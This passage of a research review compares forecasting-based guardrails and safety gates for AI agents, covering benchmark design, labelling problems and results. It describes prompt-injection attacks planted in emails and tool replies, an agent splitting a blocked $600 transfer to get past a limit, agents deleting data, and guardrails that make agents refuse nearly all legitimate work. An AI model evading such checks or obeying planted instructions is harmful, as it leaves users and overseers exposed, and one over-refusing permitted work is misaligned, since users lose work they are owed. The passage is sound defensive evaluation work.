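| Trained and used with forecasts | 7.2% | 68% |
| Trained with forecasts, judges without one | 12.3% | 56% |
| Trained without forecasts | 14.9% | 53% |
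| Given the true continuation | 5.2% | 68% |

As with DreamGuard, forecasting helped the model leave harmless runs alone, and here it also reduced harm. The last row shows that even with perfect forecasts, about 70% of the remaining harm would still get through, so fixing most of VANGUARD's mistakes would also require better judgement.

VANGUARD also needs much of a run as input before it becomes reliable. The average rate of harm was 28.0% when it had only the first quarter of the run, 17.5% with half and 12.1% with three-quarters.

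### Warnings that the task will fail

World models can also warn an agent that it is about to waste effort. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents PAWM, a system that does this for agents whose underlying model can't be retrained. The paper first tests how far ahead the predictions should reach, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and a separately trained Qwen3.5-27B making the predictions. The tests use ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, and WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites.

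| Prediction shown to the agent | ScienceWorld: tasks solved | WebArena-Lite: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| The whole rest of the task | 65.6% | 71.1% |

Forecasts of a single step were too short to help much, and on the websites, agents did slightly worse with a forecast of the whole task than with no forecast. The researchers suggest that errors build up in long forecasts and distract an agent that had been acting correctly. The differences on WebArena-Lite are small, though.

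They then examined which predictions led the agent to change its action. A language model read 400 predictions that were followed by a change and 400 that were not. It found a warning of failure or lack of progress in 76.8% of the first group and 29.0% of the second. These percentages don't measure how often the warnings were right. To measure that, the researchers would have had to carry out the original actions and see whether they failed.

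In this early version, the agent did nearly as well when it received only the warnings as when it received every prediction. In ScienceWorld, it received a warning at 44% of steps, changed its action after 37% of those warnings, and solved 65.2% of the tasks. On the websites, it received a warning at 28% of steps, changed its action after 46% of them, and solved 72.9% of the tasks, which is no real improvement on having no predictions.

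PAWM is therefore trained to warn the agent only when it predicts a failure. Wang and colleagues had the agent attempt each training task three times. Another model compared successful and failed attempts, found the step where the failed attempt went wrong, and wrote a warning for that step. The warning could use only what the agent had seen by then, so that it would not depend on hindsight. PAWM was trained on these examples and then alongside the agent, with a reward when the agent completed the task. After a warning, the agent reconsiders its action but may keep it.

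| Help given to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ScienceWorld: tasks solved | WebArena-Lite: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Record of a similar solved task | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Advice before the task | 69.2% | 74.3% |
| PAWM, trained on examples only | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| PAWM, after practice | 78.9% | 80.4% |

Before practice, showing the agent one similar solved task in ScienceWorld helped nearly as much as PAWM did, so much of the gain there didn't require a forecast. After practice, PAWM was clearly better than the alternatives in both settings. But PAWM is rewarded during practice for any warning that leads to success, even if the failure it predicts would never have happened. The higher scores therefore don't show that its warnings became more accurate.

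As with PreFlect, a false alarm does little harm here. But a gate that blocks actions would need a measured false alarm rate, and Wang and colleagues don't report one for PAWM. Zhao and colleagues also found that relying more on predictions does not always make agents safer.

PAWM also improved the results of four other agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, without further training. But in each setting, Wang and colleagues tested it on new tasks of the kind it had trained on. They describe their world models as specific to one environment, so a company would have to collect successful and failed runs on its own systems before it could expect similar improvements.

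## How tests of these checks are built

The scores quoted so far come from several kinds of test that measure different things. Some researchers show a checking model a single action and compare its verdict with a label. Others have the model check a recorded trajectory step by step, or let it guard an agent while the agent works. Others try the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. A checking model can do well in one kind of test and make almost no difference in another.

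### One guardrail, two tests

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested the same guardrail on fixed items and during live tasks. Both tests build on OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop jobs such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The user's request is always harmless, so any danger comes from how the agent carries it out.

The fixed test has 324 proposed actions. For each, the checking model receives the action, the user's request, a screenshot and a text description of the interface. It must label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Human annotators labelled the actions from the same information. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched their labels on 79.9% of the actions, GPT-5.1 on 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60.2%.

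For the live test, the researchers changed the environment in 45 tasks but kept each request the same. In one, the user wants some slides saved as `pre.pptx` on the desktop, where another presentation already has that name. In another, the agent has to clear YouTube pages from a browsing history that now includes two other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. A program then checks that the agent completed the task and left everything else intact. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could complete the original version of every task.

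Without a guardrail, Claude finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini checking its actions, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. The guardrail ended the other two runs after rejecting three proposals in a row. One of those two runs would have been safe.

The fixed test already contained the explanation, but the overall score did not show it. The last column of this table is calculated from the scores that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan report for each group and each label.

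| Source of the actions | Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe ones Gemini recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal OSWorld runs | 49 | 0 | – |
| A model inventing a plausible new task | 112 | 19 | 0 |
| A model inventing a plausible but unsafe task | 105 | 88 | 88 |
| Runs in the changed environments | 58 | 21 | 1 |

Gemini identified every unsafe action that a model had written to be dangerous. It would also have blocked the 19 actions in the second row, because it labeled them unrelated. But it let through most of the unsafe actions whose danger came from the state of the computer, and the live test contained only such cases.

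### Labels for every step

Researchers can use a recorded run to test whether a checking model warns at the right step, but every step needs a label, and real unsafe runs are rare. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write the runs. This language model plans a task with one unsafe step and plays both the agent and the tools. It then goes back to just before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A further run uses the same tools for a harmless task, so that a checking model can't simply learn that certain tools are dangerous.

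StepGuard, the checking model trained on these runs, predicts separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the action is unsafe. Suppose an agent reads an email that contains a planted instruction to transfer money. The risk is present from then on, but ignoring the instruction and filing the email is safe. A guardrail that didn't separate the two judgments would block everything the agent did after reading the email.

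StepGuard correctly classified 95.7% of recorded steps on AgentDojo and 73.8% on AgentHarm. Zheng and colleagues also labelled by hand 100 complete runs from another source. In 25 there was no attack, in 25 the agent met an attack but did nothing unsafe, and in 50 it acted unsafely. StepGuard correctly classified 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and 38 of the 50 safe ones. TS-Guard, the older checking model by Mou and colleagues, got 56 of the 100 right.

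*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROACT-Bench, a much larger collection of 155,780 labelled states. A state is everything that has happened up to some point in a run. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because half of the states are Chinese adaptations of the English ones and 98% come from two of the four source collections.

In PROACT-Bench, Jia and colleagues score a guardrail on whether it flags the first unsafe state without flagging any earlier one. Their own guardrail, trained on two of the sources and tested on the other two, did this in 90.6% of the unsafe runs, compared with 60.4% for TS-Guard. However, each state includes the result of the latest tool call, so the guardrail can stop the agent from continuing but can't undo that call. At PocketOS, it would have assessed the deletion only after the volume was gone. PROACT-Bench therefore tests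 how quickly a guardrail detects trouble, which is useful for stopping an attack that takes several steps, but it doesn't test a check made before each action.

### Running the agent with and without the check

Researchers run an agent on the same tasks with and without the guardrail, and measure how much harm occurs and how much harmless work gets done. They do this to learn what the agent does after the guardrail blocks an action, which fixed test items and recordings don't show.

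In Zheng and colleagues' live tests, StepGuard worked well against planted instructions but had a major drawback on AgentHarm, where the user's own requests can be malicious. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark of planted instructions in more changeable environments.

| Benchmark | Harm: no guardrail → StepGuard | Harmless work completed: no guardrail → StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
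| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 → 3.4 (score) | 70.9% → 52.8% |

Another guardrail, ShieldAgent-THU, lowered the AgentHarm score to 1.3. It would have ranked first on safety alone, but the agent completed only 18.7% of the harmless work with it in place.

The definition of success can also distort a live test. Jia and colleagues ran their guardrail on 10,439 AgentDojo attacks, and the number that succeeded fell from 2,173 to 42. They left out attacks that aim to stop the agent from finishing its task, because the guardrail ends the run when it finds danger, which is what those attackers want. The guardrail also stopped 7 of 97 runs that contained no attack.

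Chance is harder to remove from these tests. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on 300 runs of a coding agent on 100 tasks. Reviewers found 129 runs in which the guardrail prevented an abnormal action that the unguarded agent took. They found adverse effects in 32 runs, and in seven of those the agent became less safe. An agent may behave differently on a second attempt even without a guardrail, so some of these gains and losses were probably due to chance. Running each task several times under each condition would show how many.

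### Trying the action in a copy

A sandbox can replace the forecast. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a separate copy of the environment starts from the agent's current state and executes the proposed action. A checker compares the result with the safety rules, and the live environment changes only if the gate approves. In their example, an agent proposes to publish an unredacted document. The trial reveals the disclosure, and the revised draft goes through a new trial.

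Running the action in a copy shows what it does in that state, as far as the copy is accurate and the rules cover the damage. It doesn't show what happens ten steps later unless someone keeps the copy running. A copy also can't include a cloud provider's decision about whether to restore lost data, or the people who would read an email.

Sandboxes also help with labeling. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) executes proposed calls even when the guardrail would block them. The labeling model is given the results, but the guardrail gets only the information available before the call. A separate program also checks each call against the policy, and people review the labels of the test cases. In a blind review of 100 cases, the reviewers agreed with 98% of the labels.

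The resulting tests contain 1,374 episodes, half of them with a violation. Every violation uses a permitted tool, such as a transfer tool with an amount above the limit, so a list of banned tools would catch none of them. On the larger of the two test sets, the trained guardrail let a violation through in 8.2% of the episodes that contained one and blocked something in 7.5% of the harmless episodes. These are good results, but the tests mainly measure how well a guardrail applies written rules to the current state. A model can see that $600 exceeds a $500 limit without predicting what the transfer will cause.

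### Labels that share the checking model's mistakes

Four language models voted on how to label each state in PROACT-Bench, and a fifth settled disagreements. Two of the four voters belong to the Qwen family, as does the guardrail trained on the labels. Jia and colleagues report a quality score that measures how far the voters agree with the final labels, and they acknowledge that they have not had several people check where runs first become unsafe. If all the voters overlook a hazard, a guardrail that also overlooks it is scored as correct, and one that warns of it is scored as raising a false alarm. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent votes, which suggests that voters often overlook the same hazards.

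*OSGuard* shows how human labels can reveal errors that a test would otherwise miss. Gemini was the guardrail and had also generated the 217 actions in the two middle rows of the table. The annotators disagreed with the intended category in 36 cases, judging 17 of the "unsafe" actions harmless and 19 of the ordinary ones unsafe. The reported scores imply that Gemini's judgments as guardrail matched the intended category in all 36. If the intended categories had been used as labels, Gemini would have scored 100% on these actions instead of 83%.

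Labels from models can still agree well with human labels. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that its automatic judge, DeepSeek-R1, matched two human annotators on 202 of the 210 runs where the two agreed. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched 109 of the 128 labels on which human annotators agreed. LPS-Bench gives its judge a specific safety criterion for each case, which probably makes the judgement easier.

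People also disagree when they judge an agent's behavior. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, paired annotators gave the same label to only 80% of the runs. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), repeated human scores matched exactly in 91.5% of cases for the risk of tool calls, but in only 49.6% for how helpful the agent had been. The work lost to a guardrail may therefore be harder to measure than the harm the guardrail prevents, at least where no program can check the result.

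A compromise that takes less work is to have a model suggest labels and people review them. Lin and colleagues did this for DreamGuard, with two annotators working independently. The annotators may still miss a hazard that isn't in the model's suggestion.

### Hazards that are planted or too common

Researchers who write a hazard into a test may also leave a recognizable sign of it. Nearly 63% of the examples that Zheng and colleagues generated involve instructions planted in material the agent reads. A checking model can learn to detect such text without predicting what the proposed action would do.

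In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) hid the user's request from Gemini 3.8 Flash and asked it to judge steps from AgentDojo. It caught 98% of the unsafe steps and flagged 1% of the safe ones, the same as when it could read the request. Removing the agent's explanation as well barely changed its verdicts. Gemini evidently could judge these steps without knowing what the user wanted, even though in ordinary work that often determines whether an action does damage. On AgentHarm, however, hiding the request lowered its recall from 83% to 76%.

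Unsafe steps are also probably much more common in these tests than in real use. In *ToolRosetta*, 29% of the AgentDojo steps and 71% of the AgentHarm steps are unsafe. About 91% of StepGuard's warnings on AgentDojo were correct, but if only 0.1% of steps were unsafe, the rate used earlier, and its error rates stayed the same, only about 2.4% of its warnings would be correct.

### Futures that nobody recorded

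A recording usually shows only one way events unfolded after an action that nobody blocked. If a checking model predicts a leak that the agent then happens to avoid, the prediction does not match the recording and counts as wrong, even if the leak would have occurred in most other runs. Xiong and colleagues' training for JANUS has this problem because it rewards forecasts for resembling the one continuation that followed.

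*AgentPolicyForge* compared its guardrail with an agent that had the policy in its own instructions. That agent could revise its actions and still broke the policy in 14.8% of the violating episodes, against 8.2% for the guardrail. The comparison is uneven because the guardrail judged a fixed list of calls, which doesn't include what an agent would do after a block. In a live run, an agent whose $600 transfer was blocked might try two transfers of $300, and the fixed list can't show whether the guardrail would catch them.

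Jia and colleagues drop all states after the first unsafe one because a stopped agent would never reach them. This is reasonable for a guardrail that ends the run. If the guardrail instead sends the action back for revision, the test would also have to follow what the agent proposes next. The safe continuations in StepGuard's training data partly do this, but a language model wrote them, including the tools' replies. A better test would restart a working environment from the same state many times, with the original action and with the revised one, and compare how often each leads to harm.

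### Labels written by someone who knows the ending

A step can look obviously reckless to someone who knows that disaster followed. Zheng and colleagues read each of their 100 hand-checked runs to the end, then labelled it by its outcome. In PROACT-Bench, a model first looks for the point where a run turned unsafe, but only in runs that already count as unsafe overall. The voters then review the states and can correct the model's choice, but an equally risky step in a run that ended well gets less scrutiny at first.

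*OSGuard* avoids hindsight by giving the annotators exactly what the guardrail sees. As a result, a hazard that nobody could detect from the screen counts as safe, and the fixed test leaves out the least visible failures. People can recognize a latent failure only by looking at what happened later.

The PocketOS deletion would get different labels under the two methods. An annotator who knew the outcome would call it unsafe, but one who saw only the delete request couldn't know that the backups were on the volume. A fair test would record whether harm followed and whether evidence available at the time, including documents the model could have looked up, pointed to it. Missing a hazard should count against a checking model only if such evidence existed.

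### Anticipation or recognition

A model can do well on most of these tests by recognizing actions and texts that look dangerous, without predicting any consequences, so the two abilities are hard to tell apart.

| | Harmless effect | Harmful effect |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Saving `pre.pptx` on an empty desktop | Saving `pre.pptx` over another presentation |
| Looks dangerous | `DROP TABLE` on a scratch copy | `DROP TABLE` on a shop's live orders |

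A model that judges actions by how they look flags the bottom row, and one that anticipates their effects flags the right-hand column. Both models give the same answers in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so a test made mostly of those cases can't distinguish between them.

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger test part of this by rewriting recorded tool calls as shell commands with the same tool and arguments, which changes how an action looks but not what it does. The error rates of the two leading commercial models changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, and StepGuard's hardly changed. But TS-Guard's false alarm rate on AgentDojo rose from 8% to 29%, and those of three other specialized guardrails rose by 27 to 47 points. The results of these four clearly depended in part on how an action was written. The stable models may still have relied on recognition, since a planted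 instruction in the history looks the same however the agent writes its command.

The opposite test keeps the action and changes its effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 pairs in which the task, the history and the proposed action are identical and only one fact differs. In one pair, an agent proposes to upload a file, and the policy either permits or prohibits the transfer. A model that ignores the situation gives both versions the same verdict. The researchers measure

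sensitivity = P(block | unsafe version) − P(block | safe version)

which is recall minus the false alarm rate. It is 0 for a model that looks only at the action and 1 for a perfect one.

Six open models scored between 0.53 and 0.73. They did best when the changed fact was an explicit rule, scoring 0.84 to 0.95. When it was a property or later consequence of the action, five scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.95. The models therefore take the situation into account, but most miss many of the changes that matter.

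The results depended heavily on the form of the question. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59% of the unsafe versions when asked for a verdict, but when it had to choose its own next action, it took the unsafe one 98% of the time. Across all six models, presenting the choice as a checkpoint instead of a normal next step increased sensitivity by 8 to 29 points. A test should therefore use the same form of question as the gate.

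*SameFact* comes closest of these tests to measuring anticipation, but it gives the model the decisive fact, so the model doesn't have to suspect that the fact matters and look for it. The researchers also don't execute any actions, so the labels are based on the written scenario. Two annotators checked 120 pairs, and both accepted 105 on every criterion. Their most common doubt was whether the changed fact made the action unsafe.

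A stronger test could combine such pairs with a sandbox:

1. Build two copies of an environment that differ in one fact, such as whether a file of the same name already exists. The checking model must be able to find the fact, but nothing should label it as a danger.
2. Execute the same action in both copies and let the agent continue, several times over, to confirm that harm follows in only one of them. For latent failures, inspect the final state as well, as Lu and colleagues did in their simulated kitchen.
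3. Give the checking model the state before the action and permission to read but not change anything. Ask for a verdict, a probability and a description of the harm it expects.
4. Count a pair as correct only if the model blocks the harmful version for the right reason and allows the other.
5. Repeat the test with the action written in another form.

A model that always gives both versions the same verdict would get half of the verdicts right but would never get both verdicts in a pair right. A model that guessed at random would get at most a quarter of the pairs right, and fewer if it also had to name the harm. Researchers could then make the fact that determines the correct verdict harder to find by moving it from the prompt to a folder listing, and then to a provider's documentation, where the warning about PocketOS's backups was.

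## Whether predictions lead agents to safer actions

A checking model's forecasts can prevent accidents only if agents pay attention to them and respond well. Zhao and colleagues studied this by running the same agents with and without forecasts, then altering the forecasts to see what changed.

### Two environments and three conditions

They used two existing tests in which the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from how the agent carries it out, as at PocketOS. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced HarnessAudit, a set of 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task includes tools and records that the agent is allowed to use, along with plausible ones that are forbidden. The system logs every tool call, record opened and message between agents, then applies audit rules that the agents never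 see. An agent loses safety points for each violation, and more for severe ones. It earns separate points for completing the task.

Agents that score higher on task completion often score lower on safety. When Liu and colleagues ran several models in the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74 out of 100 for completion and 34 for safety, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56 for completion and 77 for safety. Violations increased with the number of actions, so an agent can improve its safety score by doing less.

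The other test, *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), puts 388 hazards into 161 tasks in simulated homes and checks for each hazard at the right moment. For example, it checks that a stained plate is clean before the agent puts an apple on it. An inspection at the end would pass an agent that wiped the plate after putting the apple on it.

Zhao and colleagues ran four agents under three conditions:

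- **No prediction.** The agent relies on its own judgement.
- **Advice.** The agent may ask a checking model to forecast the consequences of an action, and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Gate.** The checking model forecasts the consequences of each eligible action before it runs. The gate sends actions rated too risky back to the agent with feedback.

The forecasts follow the design of Chen and colleagues' SafePred. In the main comparison, the agent and the checking model used the same underlying model. The advice and gate conditions differ in both how many actions get a forecast and whether the forecast is binding, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

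### Gains on HarnessAudit, mixed results in the home

The gate raised the safety score of every agent on HarnessAudit. Each cell below gives safety first, then completion.

| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
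| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

GLM and GPT paid for their gains with 8.4 and 4.7 points of completion, while the other two agents lost little or nothing.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with other checking models for Qwen, and each time they ran Qwen again without predictions. Its safety scores in those runs were 78.8 and 77.4, compared with 76.8 in the main experiment. Qwen's score can therefore vary by about two points without any predictions, and Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is not much larger.

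The repeated experiments also don't support the idea that a different model makes a better checker. The gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points with Qwen's own forecasts, but by only 2.7 with Gemini-3.7-Flash's and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Advice lowered Qwen's safety score with all three forecasters, by between 3.4 and 5.9 points, which is too consistent to dismiss as chance.

The main measure on IS-Bench is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the checks confirmed that it did so safely.

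| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

GPT never requested advice on these tasks, but its result was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Since it received no forecasts, the drop must come from chance or from the changed instructions. Only Gemini's rise and GLM's fall under the gate are larger.

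The rise in Gemini's rate of safe completions is also doubtful. Its percentages match 32 safe completions in 157 scored runs without predictions, and 31 in 94 scored runs with the gate. If those are the true counts, the gate did not increase the number of safe completions, and the rate rose because 63 fewer runs received a score.

In one household run, a correct warning failed to prevent an unsafe action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the checking model rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although its output mentioned that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

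### How agents used advice

Agents asked for advice in 25% to 47% of the HarnessAudit runs, but in at most 16% of the household runs. On HarnessAudit, they changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. But Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from an unsafe action to a safe one in only 0% to 20% of the cases they assessed. A low figure is partly expected, since an action that was already safe can't be corrected. Still, because the agents changed their actions so often without becoming safer, they were probably reacting more to receiving feedback than to its content.

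A forecast of no risk can also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent was about to file a compliance report and asked for a forecast because it couldn't take the filing back. The checking model found no social security numbers or other private details in the report and predicted no violations. The agent filed it, and the audit recorded a violation of a rule about access to a neighbouring case. Liu and colleagues found that the most common mistakes are of this kind, where an agent chooses a sensible tool but uses it on the wrong record.

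### Forecasts tested on their own

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven models the start of a recorded run and a proposed action, and asked whether that action or a specific later one would break a safety rule. They asked about actions up to six ahead on HarnessAudit and up to three ahead on IS-Bench. The models either judged the action in question directly or first predicted the actions leading up to it.

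In this test, models with good accuracy often had weak recall, and several missed more risks beyond the first action. Recall was especially weak when the models had general safety advice instead of the rules for the task. With Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, recall was lower for every later action than for the proposed one, whichever rules and method it used. At the sixth action, with the full rules, predicting the intermediate steps gave higher accuracy but lower recall than a direct judgement, so the more accurate method missed more of the risky actions.

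The decline had exceptions. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate the environments agents work in, kept fairly steady recall when it judged directly, and some household results improved again at the third action.

The scoring probably makes long forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose an agent reads a report, drafts a summary, publishes private details and then confirms the publication. Only the third action counts as risky. A model that predicts the leak at the fourth action gets one miss and one false alarm, even though its warning would have been useful. The model also has to predict the agent's later actions, which the proposed action doesn't determine. A prediction of whether anything will go wrong within six actions would be closer to what a gate needs.

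### Altered forecasts

If accurate forecasts cause the safety gain, corrupting them should remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on HarnessAudit by keeping the gate running but changing what it received from the checking model. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated sentences, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they reversed the forecast, so the gate treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky.

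The last column of the table is safety multiplied by completion, divided by 100. It approximates the overall score that Liu and colleagues use, which is high only when safety and completion are both high.

| Feedback to Qwen3.5-27B | Safety | Completion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 | 70 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 | 64 |
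| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 | 12 |

Qwen scored higher on safety with the reversed forecast than with the correct one. Most actions are harmless, so a gate that uses the reversed forecast blocks most of what the agent tries, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. The effect was extreme for Gemini, which scored a perfect 100 on safety but 4.7 on completion. A high safety score alone is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

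In the test with unrelated text, Zhao and colleagues removed the checking model's explanation, numerical score and advice but kept its verdict, so the gate could still stop actions that the checking model judged risky. Qwen still got a good safety score without the explanation, but its completion fell by more than 10 points. GLM showed the same pattern, while Gemini lost both safety and completion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't base their decisions on the content of predictions, but the test doesn't establish this, because the verdict was still in place and Qwen needed the explanation to finish its work.

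On the combined score, all four agents still did better with the normal gate than with no prediction, by 1.5 to 6 points, so the gate did more than slow them down. To show that its predictions caused the gain, researchers would also need to compare it with a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random.

### Interruptions that cause failures

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison for task failure. They trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it separated failures from successes very well (AUROC 0.94). When the model predicted failure with more than 60% confidence, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again.

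On a set of research questions, an agent built on Qwen-3-8B answered 57% correctly without interruptions. In one comparison, interruptions from the trained predictor lowered its accuracy to 51%, barely better than the 49% it reached with random interruptions at the same rate. The accuracy of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to about 38% when it was interrupted. Nearly all of the decline came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it.

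Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the share of runs that would fail without the check, *r* is the share of those failures that the check prevents, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. The check reduces failures overall only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

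In a pilot on ALFWorld's household chores, the agent failed 89% of runs without the check (*p* = 0.89). The check rescued about 12% of those failures (*r*) and ruined about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (*d*). The formula gives a gain of 0.107 − 0.062, or 4.5 percentage points, close to what the pilot found. The check helped overall because so few runs would have succeeded without it. With the same *r* and *d*, it would have sharply lowered the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds.

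Under this formula, even a perfect predictor would have a limited benefit. It would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so *d* would be 0 and the gain would be *p* × *r*. For the research questions, Vasudev and colleagues estimated this gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points for their three agents. That implies the interruption rescued only 11% to 18% of the failing runs, because the agents seldom found a better course of action.

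They recommend having the agent do the whole task twice and picking the better result, which could gain up to 11 points with perfect selection. That works for answering questions, but when an action can't be undone, such as deleting a database, the agent can only try twice if it works in a copy.

These interruptions gave the agent little information about what was wrong. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced a standard warning with an explanation specific to the situation, the Qwen agent's score rose from 50% to 54%, but the MiniMax agent's fell from 37% to 25%. Shi and Assunção propose judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers fixes the failure. They also propose giving the agents being compared the same number of attempts, since a second try can succeed by luck.

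### Accurate predictions from a copy

Agents might use forecasts better if the forecasts were right. Zhao and colleagues' sandbox trials test this, because the gate gets the observed result instead of a prediction. Each cell again gives safety, then completion, on HarnessAudit.

| Agent | No prediction | Gate with forecast | Gate with sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
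| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Qwen and GLM were no safer with observed results than with forecasts. Gemini gained another 10 points in safety with no drop in task completion, so forecast quality seems to have limited how safely it acted.

All three agents still committed violations with the sandbox. Zhao and colleagues argue that verifying one step doesn't make the whole run safe if the agent ignores the test result when making later decisions. That may be part of the explanation, but the gate checks later actions too, so it should block any violation the sandbox detects. Some violations probably broke audit rules that the sandbox didn't check, or happened in actions that the gate wasn't set to examine. The published scores don't show how much each explanation contributes. An operator who finds violations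 after sandbox testing should therefore look for missing rules before blaming the agent.

Earlier evidence suggests that agents can fail to benefit from even an exact simulation. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that process images and text. The models could choose to try actions in an exact copy of the environment, on tasks that included pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm.

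Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. One was unchanged, GPT-5-mini improved by 2 points, and GPT-5 improved by 1. GPT-5 used the simulator in only 21% of the tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them and lost the most, falling from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate every action first, success fell further.

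According to the analysis, the agents often got stuck in loops of simulating and replanning, or misread what they saw. Many simulated a single plan to confirm it instead of comparing several. If an agent's idea was wrong, the simulation could then return a plausible picture that seemed to support it.

The experiment's rules may explain part of the loss. In the published procedure, each simulation uses up one of the agent's limited steps, so an agent forced to simulate every move can make at most half as many real moves. The study also measured success rather than safety, and its newest model dates from 2025. GPT-5's results on the two puzzle games were more encouraging, rising from 77% to 89% on one and from 6% to 14% on the other.

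### Feedback that lets the agent revise

Many gates can only allow or block an action, which gives the agent little help in finding a safe way to continue. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tri-Guard, a checking model with three possible verdicts: proceed, refuse or update the plan. An update verdict comes with written feedback on what the user wanted, what the agent is about to do and where the two differ. The agent then writes a new plan and Tri-Guard checks it, up to three times. About 93% of the updates were settled after one revision.

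To train Tri-Guard, the researchers had agents carry out harmless, harmful and contaminated tasks. In a contaminated task, an attacker has added an instruction to an honest request or to a tool's reply. GPT-5.4 then wrote feedback on each run, and the researchers kept the feedback only if its decision matched the known type of task. They labeled contaminated tasks "update" because these still contained an honest request worth completing.

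The table shows the results for a Qwen3-32B agent when the attacker's instruction arrived in a tool's reply. All the checking models worked within the same revision system.

| Checking model | Attack succeeded | Honest task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| TS-Guard | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Tri-Guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

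Sun and colleagues built Tri-Guard by training an existing model on feedback. Over four agents and two kinds of attack, it cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 10% and raised the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 28% to 69%. TS-Guard, the checking model that Mou and colleagues trained, stopped slightly more attacks, but an agent using it refused nearly everything. The model behind Tri-Guard had the same problem before it was trained on feedback, so that training made the difference.

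This is good evidence that a warning is more useful when it includes guidance on how to continue. But the test setting was favourable. The attacks in the main tests contained explicit instructions to ignore earlier ones, so the right revision was always to drop the added instruction and return to the user's request. Accidents have no such easy correction. At PocketOS, useful feedback would have had to include an instruction to find out what else was on the volume.

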